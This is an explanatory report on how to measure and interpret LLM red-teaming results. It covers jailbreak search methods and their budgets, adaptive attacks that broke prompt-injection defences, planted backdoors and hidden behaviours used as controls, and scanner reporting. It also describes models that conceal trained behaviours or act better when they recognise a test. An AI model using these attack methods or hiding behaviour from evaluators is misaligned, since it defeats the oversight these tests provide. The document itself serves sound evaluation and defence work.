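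Sampling more replies can change which loss function works best. The usual loss favors suffixes that make the model begin its reply agreeably. Beyer and colleagues instead chose suffixes that make the model's first token as unpredictable as possible. After 250 GCG steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the new loss succeeded on 29% of requests with one reply, compared with 37% for the usual loss. With 50 replies, it succeeded on 84%, compared with 79%.

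The experiment also casts doubt on how much some attacks gain from their search. The researchers drew 50 replies at every stage of an attack and compared each stage's success rate with the first stage's. Only GCG's prompts improved consistently. The templates that AutoDAN starts with already worked very well on two of the models, and much of PAIR's success may come from making more attempts rather than writing better prompts.

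The figure of 90 replies doesn't include the compute needed to judge them. If a judge as large as the target read 2,000 tokens per verdict, one GCG step would use as much compute as generating and judging only about ten replies. Drawing many replies also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies would flag at least one in a batch of 50 about 39% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. A tester who draws more replies therefore needs a first check that uses little compute, then a more careful check of whatever it flags.

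### Equal counts with unequal chances

Studies often try to compare methods fairly by giving each the same number of iterations. In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers gave three methods 500 iterations on 18 harmful goals, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. The methods were AttnGCG, a version of GCG that also tries to direct the model's attention to the adversarial suffix; GPTFuzzer, which mutates a pool of human-written templates; and PAPILLON, which starts without templates and writes new ones for each goal.

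| Method | Goals broken | Time | Fees for helper models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 3 h 9 min | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | 5 h 47 min | $2.70 |
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | 6 h 26 min | None listed |

The three methods used their iterations differently. GPTFuzzer made one new template per iteration and tried the same template on all 18 goals, for a total of 9,000 queries. PAPILLON spent up to 500 queries on each goal separately. AttnGCG used its iterations to optimize a suffix and was then scored on a single reply per goal. So GPTFuzzer's result is in effect an ASR@500, while AttnGCG's is an ASR@1.

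The difference between four goals and one could easily be chance. A lead of 15 to 4 is less likely to be chance, but it comes from a single run on one model. PAPILLON's developers had reported the opposite ranking. Martignago and colleagues suggest that the newer target resisted a search that started without templates, while some of GPTFuzzer's human-written templates may already have worked.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on 50 requests to Vicuna-7B and reversed their ranking by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. One attack, DeepInception, places the request inside a layered fictional story, while the other rewrites the request over several rounds.

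| Set-up | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original: one reply for DeepInception, five searches of up to five rounds for rewriting | 32% | 64% |
| Revised: five replies for DeepInception, one search of up to five rounds for rewriting | 66% | 16% |

The revised set-up limited both attacks to at most five replies per request. It also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer replies from the effect of fewer searches. The attacks also used different amounts of computation, because rewriting needs extra model calls to rephrase prompts and check for refusals. The researchers ran each set-up once and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

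The choice of judge changed the ranking even more. Nguyen and colleagues also translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back into English. Across three models, this attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and in 2.7% when Qwen3-30B scored how specific and convincing the replies were. It ranked first of eight attacks by the phrase check and last by the model judge. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies, they found that 31 only translated the request back.

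In the same study, the researchers also sent each unaltered request 100 times to Llama 2 at their software's default temperature. By Qwen3-30B's scores, 50% of the requests produced at least one failure, or about 42% by an informal reading of the replies. None of the eight attacks had exceeded 30% on that model. GCG had reached 18% with 250 steps, each testing 512 suffixes, and a single final reply. At the token lengths used earlier, the GCG run would process about 13 million tokens per request, compared with 25,000 for the 100 plain replies. A tester who wants to know whether an attack adds anything should compare it with the unaltered request, using the same number of replies for each.

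### Why these results can all hold

The comparisons have different winners because they differ in what they count as success, how long each search runs and what it starts from.

| Comparison | Success | Budget | Starting point | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Claudini* | Low loss on ten random tokens | $10^{17}$ FLOPs | No templates | Gradient methods |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | Harmful reply | 250,000 loss evaluations | No templates | GCG and random local search about level |
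| Boreiko and colleagues | Harmful reply | Up to 100,000 tests for PRS and 256,000 for GCG | Template and starting suffix for PRS | Random local search |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Half of the requests broken | Up to ten steps | Eight ready-made templates for the template attack | Templates |
| Martignago and colleagues | Harmful reply | 500 iterations | Human-written templates for GPTFuzzer | GPTFuzzer |

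The first two rows, which both include Llama 2 7B, differ most sharply. GCG was far better than random local search at forcing random tokens, but the two did about equally well at producing harmful replies. The size of the budget doesn't explain the difference. On a model with seven billion parameters, $10^{17}$ FLOPs allows at most about 285,000 evaluations of a 15-token suffix and a ten-token target, close to the 250,000 in the other test.

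The task is a more likely explanation. A gradient helps most when few replacements lower the loss, and ten arbitrary tokens should be much harder to force than an agreeable opening. No one has tested this directly, but if it is right, a gradient should help more when a tester wants an AI agent to issue one exact command than when any harmful reply will do.

PRS could rank near the bottom in one benchmark and first in another because its starting points differed. It used random local search in both, but it had a template and a good first suffix only in the second. Templates also produce results quickly on a small budget, but their supply is limited. Once all eight of Ehghaghi and colleagues' templates have failed on a request, further draws only produce new replies to the same eight prompts. A search that can create new inputs can gain more from a larger budget.

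Papers also differ widely in how many attempts they allow per request. Beyer and colleagues list one for GCG as first published, 90 for PAIR and 10,000 for best-of-N.

These comparisons all measure how many requests a method breaks or how low it gets the loss. None counts distinct failures, so equal scores don't show whether two methods found the same weaknesses. A tester can learn more by running several methods on the same requests and recording which requests only one method broke.

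The differences in computation also suggest trying repeated sampling and templates before gradient-guided search. Beyer and colleagues estimate that a 250-step GCG run uses as much computation as generating about 22,500 replies. One percent of that budget would cover 225 replies, enough to send the plain request 100 times and try each of eight templates 15 times. A tester with access to the weights could then use the other 99% for gradient-guided search on the requests that have not yet produced a failure.

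## What does it mean when an optimized search finds nothing?

If some requests still produce no failure after a tester has sent them plainly, tried the templates and run a long gradient-guided search, either the model handles those requests safely or the search was too weak to break it. Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers faced the same question years before chatbots became common, and most of the defences they re-examined had survived only weak attacks.

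### Why a search can miss a failure

A successful search produces an input that makes the model fail, which settles whether such an input exists. Anyone with access to the model can send that input again, read the reply and check that the judge was right to call it a failure. An unsuccessful search produces nothing that can be checked this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry in computer vision, where an attacker needs only one way around a defence but the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

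An optimized search is still worth running, because random testing is unlikely to find very rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. A good optimizer might find it quickly, so an optimized search that finds nothing is some evidence that no such failure exists.

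A search can miss an existing failure because it optimizes the wrong quantity. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes evaluations whose loss function matched the attack's goal so poorly that even a perfect optimizer could fail. The token-forcing loss is also an imperfect proxy for failure.

The search can also get stuck in a local optimum, where replacing any single token doesn't improve the suffix but replacing two at once would. The gradient may also mislead the search. If the loss is shaped like a staircase, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, even when a lower step is close by. Finally, the search may stop too early, as a ten-step GCG run is likely to. In all of these cases, the tester sees a log with no failures.

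### Defences that fell to better attacks

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people barely notice, yet a classifier mislabels it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that were designed to resist such images. Seven of the nine made gradients useless to an attacker, in some cases by accident. After working around this, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the conditions that the defences' designers had set.

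Designers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 newer defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They used only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

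The same thing happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the researchers checked the successes by hand to rule out mistakes by the judge. Three of the defences against prompt injection show the size of the change:

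| Defence | How it works | Fixed set of attacks | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

The result also depended on what the attacker knew. Against MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any details of the defence and 95% with them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

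Even a strong search may look weak a year later. In *Claudini*, AI agents wrote new attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for other models. The best one succeeded on 80% of harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method with the same computation. On a 70-billion-parameter model with the MetaSecAlign defence, an agent-written attack reached 100%, while the best existing method reached 82% after tuning.

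Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own careful analysis. *Claudini* proposes automated adaptive attacks as the minimum standard for testing a defence. Its results weaken that argument, at least for token search with access to the weights, but its agents did much worse without a library of published methods.

### Warning signs

A few checks can reveal some weak searches. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the search finds more failures. They also advise starting from several random points (ten or more have worked well in the past) and running a search that doesn't use gradients. If random search finds failures that the gradient-guided search missed, the gradient is probably misleading.

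In the last check, a tie between random and gradient-guided search is weak evidence that anything is masking a language model's gradient, because random local search roughly matched GCG even on Llama 2 with no added defence.

Passing these checks doesn't show that a search is strong, either. Many researchers treated five signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test for useless gradients, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases. To judge how strongly a clean result suggests that there are no failures, a tester has to measure how often the search finds a failure when one exists.

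### What a clean campaign is worth

Kaur gives a formula for this. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. Both depend on the search, its budget and the judge as well as on the model. After $n$ independent campaigns that find nothing,

$$\text{new odds that the model is unsafe} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}.$$

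Evidence of this kind is often measured in bits, where one bit halves the odds. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, a clean campaign divides the odds by nine, which is 3.17 bits. If $q_0$ is 0.85 instead, it reduces the odds by only a third, which is 0.58 bits.

| | $q_1 = 0.9$, $q_0 = 0.1$ | $q_1 = 0.9$, $q_0 = 0.85$ |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from one clean campaign | 3.17 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 50%, after one clean campaign | 10% | 40% |
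| The same after five clean campaigns | 0.002% | 12% |
| Clean campaigns needed to divide the odds by 100 | 3 | 12 |

The two searches succeed equally often against unsafe models, so a tester who looked only at attack success rates couldn't tell them apart. But the second search finds something in almost every model. This can happen if it runs long enough to break models that are safe enough for ordinary use, or if the judge often flags harmless outputs as failures. Such a search is almost as likely to find nothing in an unsafe model as in an acceptable one.

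A search that separates unsafe models from acceptable ones well is very efficient. Kaur calculates that one campaign in which such a search finds no failures provides as much evidence as about 4,400 failure-free tests from a fixed set of prompts, if the unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable model on one in 2,000.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, Kaur's rule is to release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold takes the three or twelve clean campaigns shown in the table.

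### Why 500 queries can be one trial

An adaptive search that starts in an unpromising region may spend all 500 of its queries there, and the 500 clean results would then all be due to where it started. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial must start with a new random seed or a different operator and carry nothing over from the first.

Counting queries instead of campaigns makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. At 95% confidence, 500 independent tests without a failure put the failure rate at no more than 0.6%, but one campaign without a failure only puts the chance that a campaign succeeds at no more than 95%. Kaur considers counting queries the most likely way for a tester to misuse the formula.

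Many short campaigns don't always give more evidence than one long one. Suppose that 5,000 queries are enough for either one long campaign with a 90% chance of finding a failure in an unsafe model or ten short ones, and that none of them raises false alarms. The ten short campaigns give more evidence only if each has more than a 21% chance of success. At 30% each, they give 5.1 bits of evidence, compared with 3.3 for the long campaign, but at 15% they give only 2.3.

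### Testing the search on planted failures

The formula can't be used without a value for $q_1$. Laboratories in other sciences get this value from positive controls, which are samples known to contain whatever the test should detect. In red-teaming, a positive control is a reference model known to have the failure. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them.

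Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, used this idea to check 13 published defences for image classifiers. They replaced the last layer of each classifier with a new one, trained so that every test image had at least one adversarial example within the permitted amount of change. Then they ran the defence designers' own attack on the modified classifier. A sound attack should find nearly all of these examples, and the pass mark was 95%.

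Eleven of the 13 original attacks failed. One found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The designers of the classifier it targeted had reported 60% accuracy under attack. Zimmermann and colleagues corrected a mistake in the attack's code and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found every planted example, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 1% or less.

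A search can pass such a test and still be inadequate, as happened in two of the 13 flawed evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the designers had aimed it at the wrong label, which the test couldn't detect. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. The researchers advise running a random search on the planted failures as well. If it does about as well as the optimizer, passing the test is very weak evidence that the optimized search is adequate.

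### How many planted failures do searches find?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Backdoors make convenient positive controls because the tester already knows the triggers. The organizers of a 2023 competition planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Contestants received all the targets but the triggers for only 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

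Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that the winning entry, a version of GCG, forced outputs that scored 0.987 out of 1 for similarity to the targets. GCG as first published scored 0.068. But the winning entry produced these outputs with strings other than the planted triggers. Its strings scored only 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers, while random sentences in a similar style scored between 0.14 and 0.17.

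Whether finding an unintended trigger counts as a success depends on what the tester wants to know. The search is very good at showing that the model can produce a given output, but almost useless for finding out how someone tampered with it. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that models may have unintended triggers even when nobody has planted one. If so, the search would also succeed on many clean models, and $q_0$ would be high.

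Different searchers can get very different results from the same models. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, planted a different backdoor in each of five copies of Llama 2 7B, and 12 teams tried to find strings that made the replies as harmful as possible. On the organizers' scale, the best team's strings achieved 91% of the increase in harmfulness that the planted triggers caused. The bottom three teams achieved 6% or less.

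One team recovered one of the triggers exactly and another almost exactly. But on the fifth model, ten of the 12 teams covered less than a third of the distance, even though the model contained a powerful backdoor. Working alone, most of these teams could have concluded that the model was fairly safe.

Searches for hidden behaviours can also miss what is there. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times, making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour each time. With ordinary chat tools, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%, and the worst lowered it to 22.3%.

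The results vary widely between behaviours, which these averages don't show. The table compares how the agent did with chat alone and how it did when it could also read conversations collected by Petri, another auditing agent.

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri's conversations as well |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

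A tester would therefore need a separate $q_1$ for each kind of failure. The 58% is also a generous estimate, because the agent always made ten guesses and the scorer knew which behaviour to look for. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to decide which guess to believe, and the agent would presumably make ten guesses about a clean model too.

### From planted failures to bits

Suppose a tester prepares 20 models with one planted failure each and 20 acceptable ones, and runs one campaign on each model. The campaigns find 18 of the 20 planted failures and raise no false alarms. A campaign on the model under test then finds nothing.

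At face value, $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is zero, so the clean result divides the odds by ten. But with only 20 models, the true $q_1$ could be as low as 72% and the true $q_0$ as high as 14%, each at one-sided 95% confidence.

| Controls | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Odds multiplied by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 found, 0 of 20 false alarms, point estimates | 90% | 0% | 0.10 | 3.3 bits |
| The same controls, 95% bounds | 72% | 14% | 0.33 | 1.6 bits |
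| 90 of 100 found, 0 of 100 false alarms, 95% bounds | 84% | 3% | 0.17 | 2.6 bits |

Starting from even odds, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 9% in the first row but only to 25% in the second. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about $q_1$, so a tester who can add more reference models should start with ones that have planted failures. Acceptable reference models pose a different problem, because they may have unknown natural failures. Kaur considers $q_0$ harder to estimate than $q_1$ and suggests using an upper bound on it, which makes the estimate of the evidence conservative.

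Real figures of this kind are rare, but some exist for a scanner that Microsoft researchers describe in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026). It prompts a model to reproduce parts of its training data and looks for possible triggers in the output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 tampered models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. A clean scan therefore provides 3.0 bits of evidence against tampering using the point estimates of these rates, or 1.7 bits using their 95% bounds.

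Repeating the campaign may not help as much as the formula suggests. If the two misses were bad luck, a second clean campaign raises the total from 3.3 to 6.6 bits. If the search always misses those two kinds of failure, the total stays at 3.3 bits however many campaigns the tester runs. The tester can find out which by running several new campaigns on the two models whose failures the search missed.

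### Are planted failures too easy to find?

All of this assumes that the search is as good at finding natural failures as planted ones, and there are reasons to doubt that. Rando and colleagues put the trigger in a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong. The two best teams also looked for the tokens that had changed most by comparing the five models with one another, which an auditor with a single model can't do. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year mentioned in a prompt. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

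Whether a search finds a planted behaviour also depends on how the behaviour was planted. In *AuditBench*, the best tool identified the behaviour in about 85% of runs when the model had learned it from documents describing it. The overall average was 58%, which implies a rate of only about 31% for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour itself. The Microsoft scanner has a similar limitation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsession with a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered models, also warns that methods for reconstructing triggers assume the triggers are small and consistent.

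Planted failures that are easy to find are still useful for rejecting a search. A search that finds only 4% of them will not reliably find harder natural failures. To draw a conclusion from a search that finds nothing, the tester needs several kinds of planted failures and should use the success rate on the hardest kind that seems realistic. Some planted failures may also be harder to find than natural ones, because a backdoor can depend on one exact string, while many different suffixes can get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

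Failures that people have found by hand provide a better comparison because nobody planted them. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Every human success proves that a failure existed, so 69% is a direct estimate of $q_1$ on natural failures. With no false alarms, a clean result from that search would provide 1.7 bits of evidence against a failure. The estimate covers only failures that people can find, and would be too high or too low for defences unlike the selected ones.

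### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Kaur points out that the value of $q_1$ measured on a reference model would then be too high for the model under test. Suppose half of all unsafe models recognize the test and behave perfectly throughout, and the search catches the other half 90% of the time with no false alarms. One clean campaign then provides 0.86 bits of evidence instead of 3.3. No number of clean campaigns can provide more than one bit, because half of the unsafe models would pass all of them.

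This is less of a concern for failures that are unlikely to be strategic, such as a model breaking its rules because of a stray space at the end of a prompt. For failures that a model might conceal, the tester can use reference models trained to conceal them. Sheshadri and colleagues did part of this by training their models not to confess, and several tools that had helped the agent with easier models then made its results worse. But denying a habit when asked is different from dropping it during tests, so these results don't give a value of $q_1$ for models that drop the habit. A model may also easily recognize long strings of gibberish as a test. If so, the tester would need to include campaigns that use only prompts resembling real traffic.

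## What should a scanner report after a fixed budget?

The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how many independent trials the search ran, how many failures its judge misses and how often it finds planted failures. A scanner is a program that runs a library of attacks on a model and reports the results, so it can count the tests it ran. Current scanners often present this count in a way that is easy to misread, and their reports seldom include the other two figures.

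### What current scanners report

garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia, has more than 190 probes, each aimed at a particular weakness. By default, garak sends every prompt five times. A detector, its name for a judge, scores each output from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a failure. garak marks a probe as FAIL if any output reaches the threshold. If none does, the row ends with a count such as 840/840, which means that all 840 outputs seemed acceptable.

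Those 840 outputs came from 168 prompts, with five outputs per prompt. If all 840 were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.36%. If the five outputs for each prompt always passed or failed together, the bound would be 1.8%.

According to garak's *Reporting*, the scanner adds 95% confidence intervals to its success rates once it has at least 30 results. It uses the bootstrap, which resamples the results thousands of times with replacement and measures how much the rate varies between samples. A plain bootstrap can't measure uncertainty when there are no failures. Every sample drawn from 840 passes contains only passes, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The only other setting turns intervals off, so a tester has to calculate the zero-failure bound separately.

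When a scan finds failures, the tester should compute bootstrap confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping all of a prompt's repeated outputs together so that five near-identical replies don't count as five independent pieces of evidence.

garak also reports success by number of attempts. If $c$ of a prompt's $n$ outputs are failures, the chance that $k$ of them, picked at random, include at least one failure is

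$$\text{hit@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and garak averages this over the prompts. A prompt that fails once in five tries scores 20% at one attempt, 40% at two and 100% at five. The formula can't go beyond the number of outputs per prompt, so a default scan gives no figure for an attacker who tries a hundred times.

PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, has a mode that tries up to a set number of attack techniques on each objective and moves on after the first success. Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* explains that the program sometimes picks a technique at random and otherwise picks the one with the best record so far. In PyRIT, "failure" means that the attack failed. Microsoft also warns that "completed" means only that an attack finished running.

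Reporting tools can lose some of the evidence. DefectDojo, a tool for tracking security findings, doesn't import PyRIT attacks that the target refused, so a scan in which the target refused everything leaves no findings, whether it ran ten attacks or ten thousand. According to Microsoft, PyRIT's function for the share of objectives achieved returns an integer, so two successes in 520 attacks would come out as 0.

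Scanners also count repeated successes differently. Palo Alto Networks explains that its commercial product, Prisma AIRS, runs each prompt several times but counts multiple successes as one. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* describes a similar rule: a test case counts as breached if any of several attack strategies works. Suppose a scan sends 100 prompts five times each, and ten of the prompts each produce one failure. The failure rate is 2% per output and 10% per prompt. Both rates are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't work out the other.

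The reports that developers publish with new models have the same problem. None of the nine that Kaur reviewed described how strongly repeated or related outputs depended on one another. Without that information, a published failure rate of 2% per attempt could mean that anywhere from 2% to 18% of requests fail at least once in ten attempts. The figure is 2% if the same few requests always fail and the rest never do, and 18% if every request has an independent 2% chance of failing on each attempt.

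### How scanners handle the judge

garak adjusts its intervals for a detector's sensitivity and specificity when it has those figures, and assumes a perfect detector when it doesn't. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* acknowledges that some detectors have no such figures. PyRIT displays its judges' accuracy next to the attack results, though only for judges that someone has already evaluated, as Microsoft (2026) explains. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* advises readers to look at recall, another name for sensitivity, when missed jailbreaks are the main worry.

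In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much garak's results depend on the judge. They collected about 23,000 outputs from three models and scored each with both garak's default detectors and a language model. The two disagreed on more than 5% of the outputs in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them. Measured against a third model's verdicts, their method raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. The third model also makes mistakes, although a check against human labels supported its verdicts. Changing the judge could move the reported success rates by as much as 33% in either direction.

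Some outputs get no verdict. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, a run with one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict has an accuracy of 50%, because the last two are left out of the calculation (UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*). If 200 of 3,000 red-team outputs are left out and the rest pass, the upper bound on the failure rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%, but that assumes the 200 were like the others. A judge model may refuse to read the most harmful outputs, so a report should give the number of unscored outputs, and someone should read a sample of them. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* makes the same point more formally, treating a requirement as unproved if its test is inconclusive.

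### One scan of 10,000 queries

Suppose a tester has 10,000 queries to spend on an open model and divides them between three methods. The judge flags nothing.

| Part of the scan | Queries | Independent trials | What the clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 fixed suffixes on each of 10 requests, deterministic decoding | 2,000 | None needed: the list is complete | None of these 2,000 inputs causes a failure |
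| Prompts drawn independently from a stated distribution | 3,000 | 3,000 | The failure rate on that distribution is at most 0.1% |
| Adaptive campaigns of 500 queries each | 5,000 | 10 | Another such campaign has at most a 26% chance of finding a failure |

The first row involves no statistics. It covers all 2,000 inputs and is correct provided the judge is right and the decoding is deterministic. It doesn't extend to a 201st suffix, because the tester chose the 200 suffixes instead of drawing them at random. The US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of questions the benchmark represents. Estimates for the larger population have wider confidence intervals.

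If the model samples its outputs, the first row becomes a statistical result. Let $p_i$ be the chance that input $i$ fails, and $\bar{p}$ the average of these chances. Then

$$\Pr(\text{no failures}) = \prod_{i=1}^{2000}(1-p_i) \le (1-\bar{p})^{2000}.$$

The zero-failure bound of 0.15% therefore holds for the average failure rate even though the inputs differ, but any one input could fail nine times out of ten and have passed by luck.

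The 3,000 samples in the second row bound the failure rate and also give some evidence about which of two candidate rates is more likely. Kaur lists increasingly strong claims and the number of clean tests each one needs. For a tester deciding between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 1,386 clean tests to halve the odds of the higher rate and 4,602 to cut them to a tenth. The 3,000 samples cut those odds by a factor of 4.5.

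For the campaigns, treating all 5,000 queries as independent trials would give a bound of 0.06%, more than 400 times smaller than 26%. It would be a bound on the wrong quantity, because an adaptive search doesn't draw its inputs from a fixed distribution. The 26% also depends on the length of a campaign. A tester could divide the same 5,000 queries into 100 campaigns of 50 and report a bound of 3%, but that bound would apply to a much weaker search.

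Adding the parts together is also a mistake, because "no failures in 10,000 queries" suggests a bound of 0.03%, which none of the three parts supports. Reporting two 95% bounds also leaves up to a 10% chance that at least one is wrong. To be 95% confident in both, the tester can calculate each at 97.5% confidence, which raises the bounds to 0.12% and 31%.

### How to divide the budget

The three-way split suits a tester who has no single question to answer. A developer checking whether an update has brought back old failures should spend most of the queries on a fixed list of inputs that once caused failures. A tester who needs a failure rate can calculate the sample size from the rate they need to rule out. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and 0.05% takes about 6,000. The tester has to set these queries aside first, because neither a fixed list nor an adaptive search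 can estimate the failure rate.

To test whether a determined attacker can break a safeguard, a tester should start with a round of plain requests and templates, then use nearly all of the budget for adaptive search. The tester can decide how many queries each campaign needs by running the search on reference models with planted failures. If half of those failures turn up only after the 400th query, a 250-query campaign will miss them.

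A tester's access to the model limits the choice of search method. On a hosted model that returns only text, campaigns have to rely on the judge's scores or on an attacker model that reads the replies. Sampling several outputs per input also reduces how many inputs enumeration can cover, since 2,000 queries cover only 400 inputs at five outputs each. A tester with the weights can run gradient-guided search, but 500 queries wouldn't cover even one standard GCG step, which tests 512 suffixes. Gradient search needs its own budget, stated in loss evaluations or FLOPs.

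The tester should also fix the sampling distribution before looking at the results of any campaign. A tester who has seen the results may be tempted to add prompts like those that almost caused a failure, and the measured rate will then reflect the tester's suspicions more than how people use the model. It is also sensible to reserve a few hundred queries, because the tester will need to resend any prompt that causes a failure to find out how often the failure recurs.

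### When to stop

For an estimate of the failure rate, the safest rule is to fix the number of tests in advance and run them all. A tester who stops at the first failure, on test $N$, might estimate the rate as $1/N$. If the true rate is $p$, the average of that estimate over many scans is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

When the true failure rate is 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, because scans that find a failure early overestimate the rate. One scan in a hundred finds a failure on its first test and records a rate of 100%.

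A tester who wants to save queries can instead stop at the $r$th failure, with $r$ at least two, and estimate the failure rate as $(r-1)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of tests run. This estimate is correct on average. If the fifth failure occurs on test 401, the estimate is 4/400, or 1%.

Extending a scan after a disappointing result causes a smaller error. Suppose a tester plans 3,000 tests to support a bound of 0.1%, but one fails and the bound rises to 0.16%. With one failure allowed, a bound of 0.1% takes about 4,740 tests, so the tester might run another 1,740 and claim the original bound if they all pass. Under this policy, the tester has a 7.6% chance of claiming the bound for a model whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1%. The chance would have been 5% if the tester had planned 4,740 tests with one failure allowed from the start.

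Stopping early is fine if the scan only needs to show whether each request can be broken, but it distorts comparisons between techniques. In a scan like PyRIT's adaptive mode, a technique tried second gets only the requests that the first one failed to break, so its success rate tends to be lower than it would be on the full set.

It can also make attacks seem to need fewer queries than they do. For example, a scanner might try ten requests, with a limit of 500 queries each, and find failures on six of them after 3, 5, 10, 40, 80 and 300 queries, but none on the other four.

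| Measure of cost | Queries |
|---|---|
| Average to first failure, broken requests only | 73 |
| Median to first failure, all ten requests | 190 |
| Total queries divided by failures found | 406 |

The average of 73 leaves out the 2,000 queries spent on the four surviving requests. A report can also give the 95th percentile, which is unknown here and should appear as "more than 500". *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, published by Promptfoo, the company behind another scanner, points out that research groups differ on what counts as an attempt, so the report should define the unit it counts.

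### What to write down

Kaur proposes a 22-field template, filled in once for each harm category and each model. The table applies the most useful fields to the two statistical parts of the 10,000-query scan.

| Field | Independent samples | Adaptive campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Trial unit | One prompt | One campaign of 500 queries |
| Failures and trials | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 10 |
| Outputs per prompt | 1 | As many as the search sent |
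| Dependence between trials | Number of prompts per template, and their correlation | None if each campaign starts afresh |
| 95% upper bound | 0.1% of outputs | 26% of campaigns |
| Judge | Version, rule, threshold and measured sensitivity | The same, and whether it also guided the search |
| Success on reference models | Optional | Share of planted failures found, and of acceptable models flagged |
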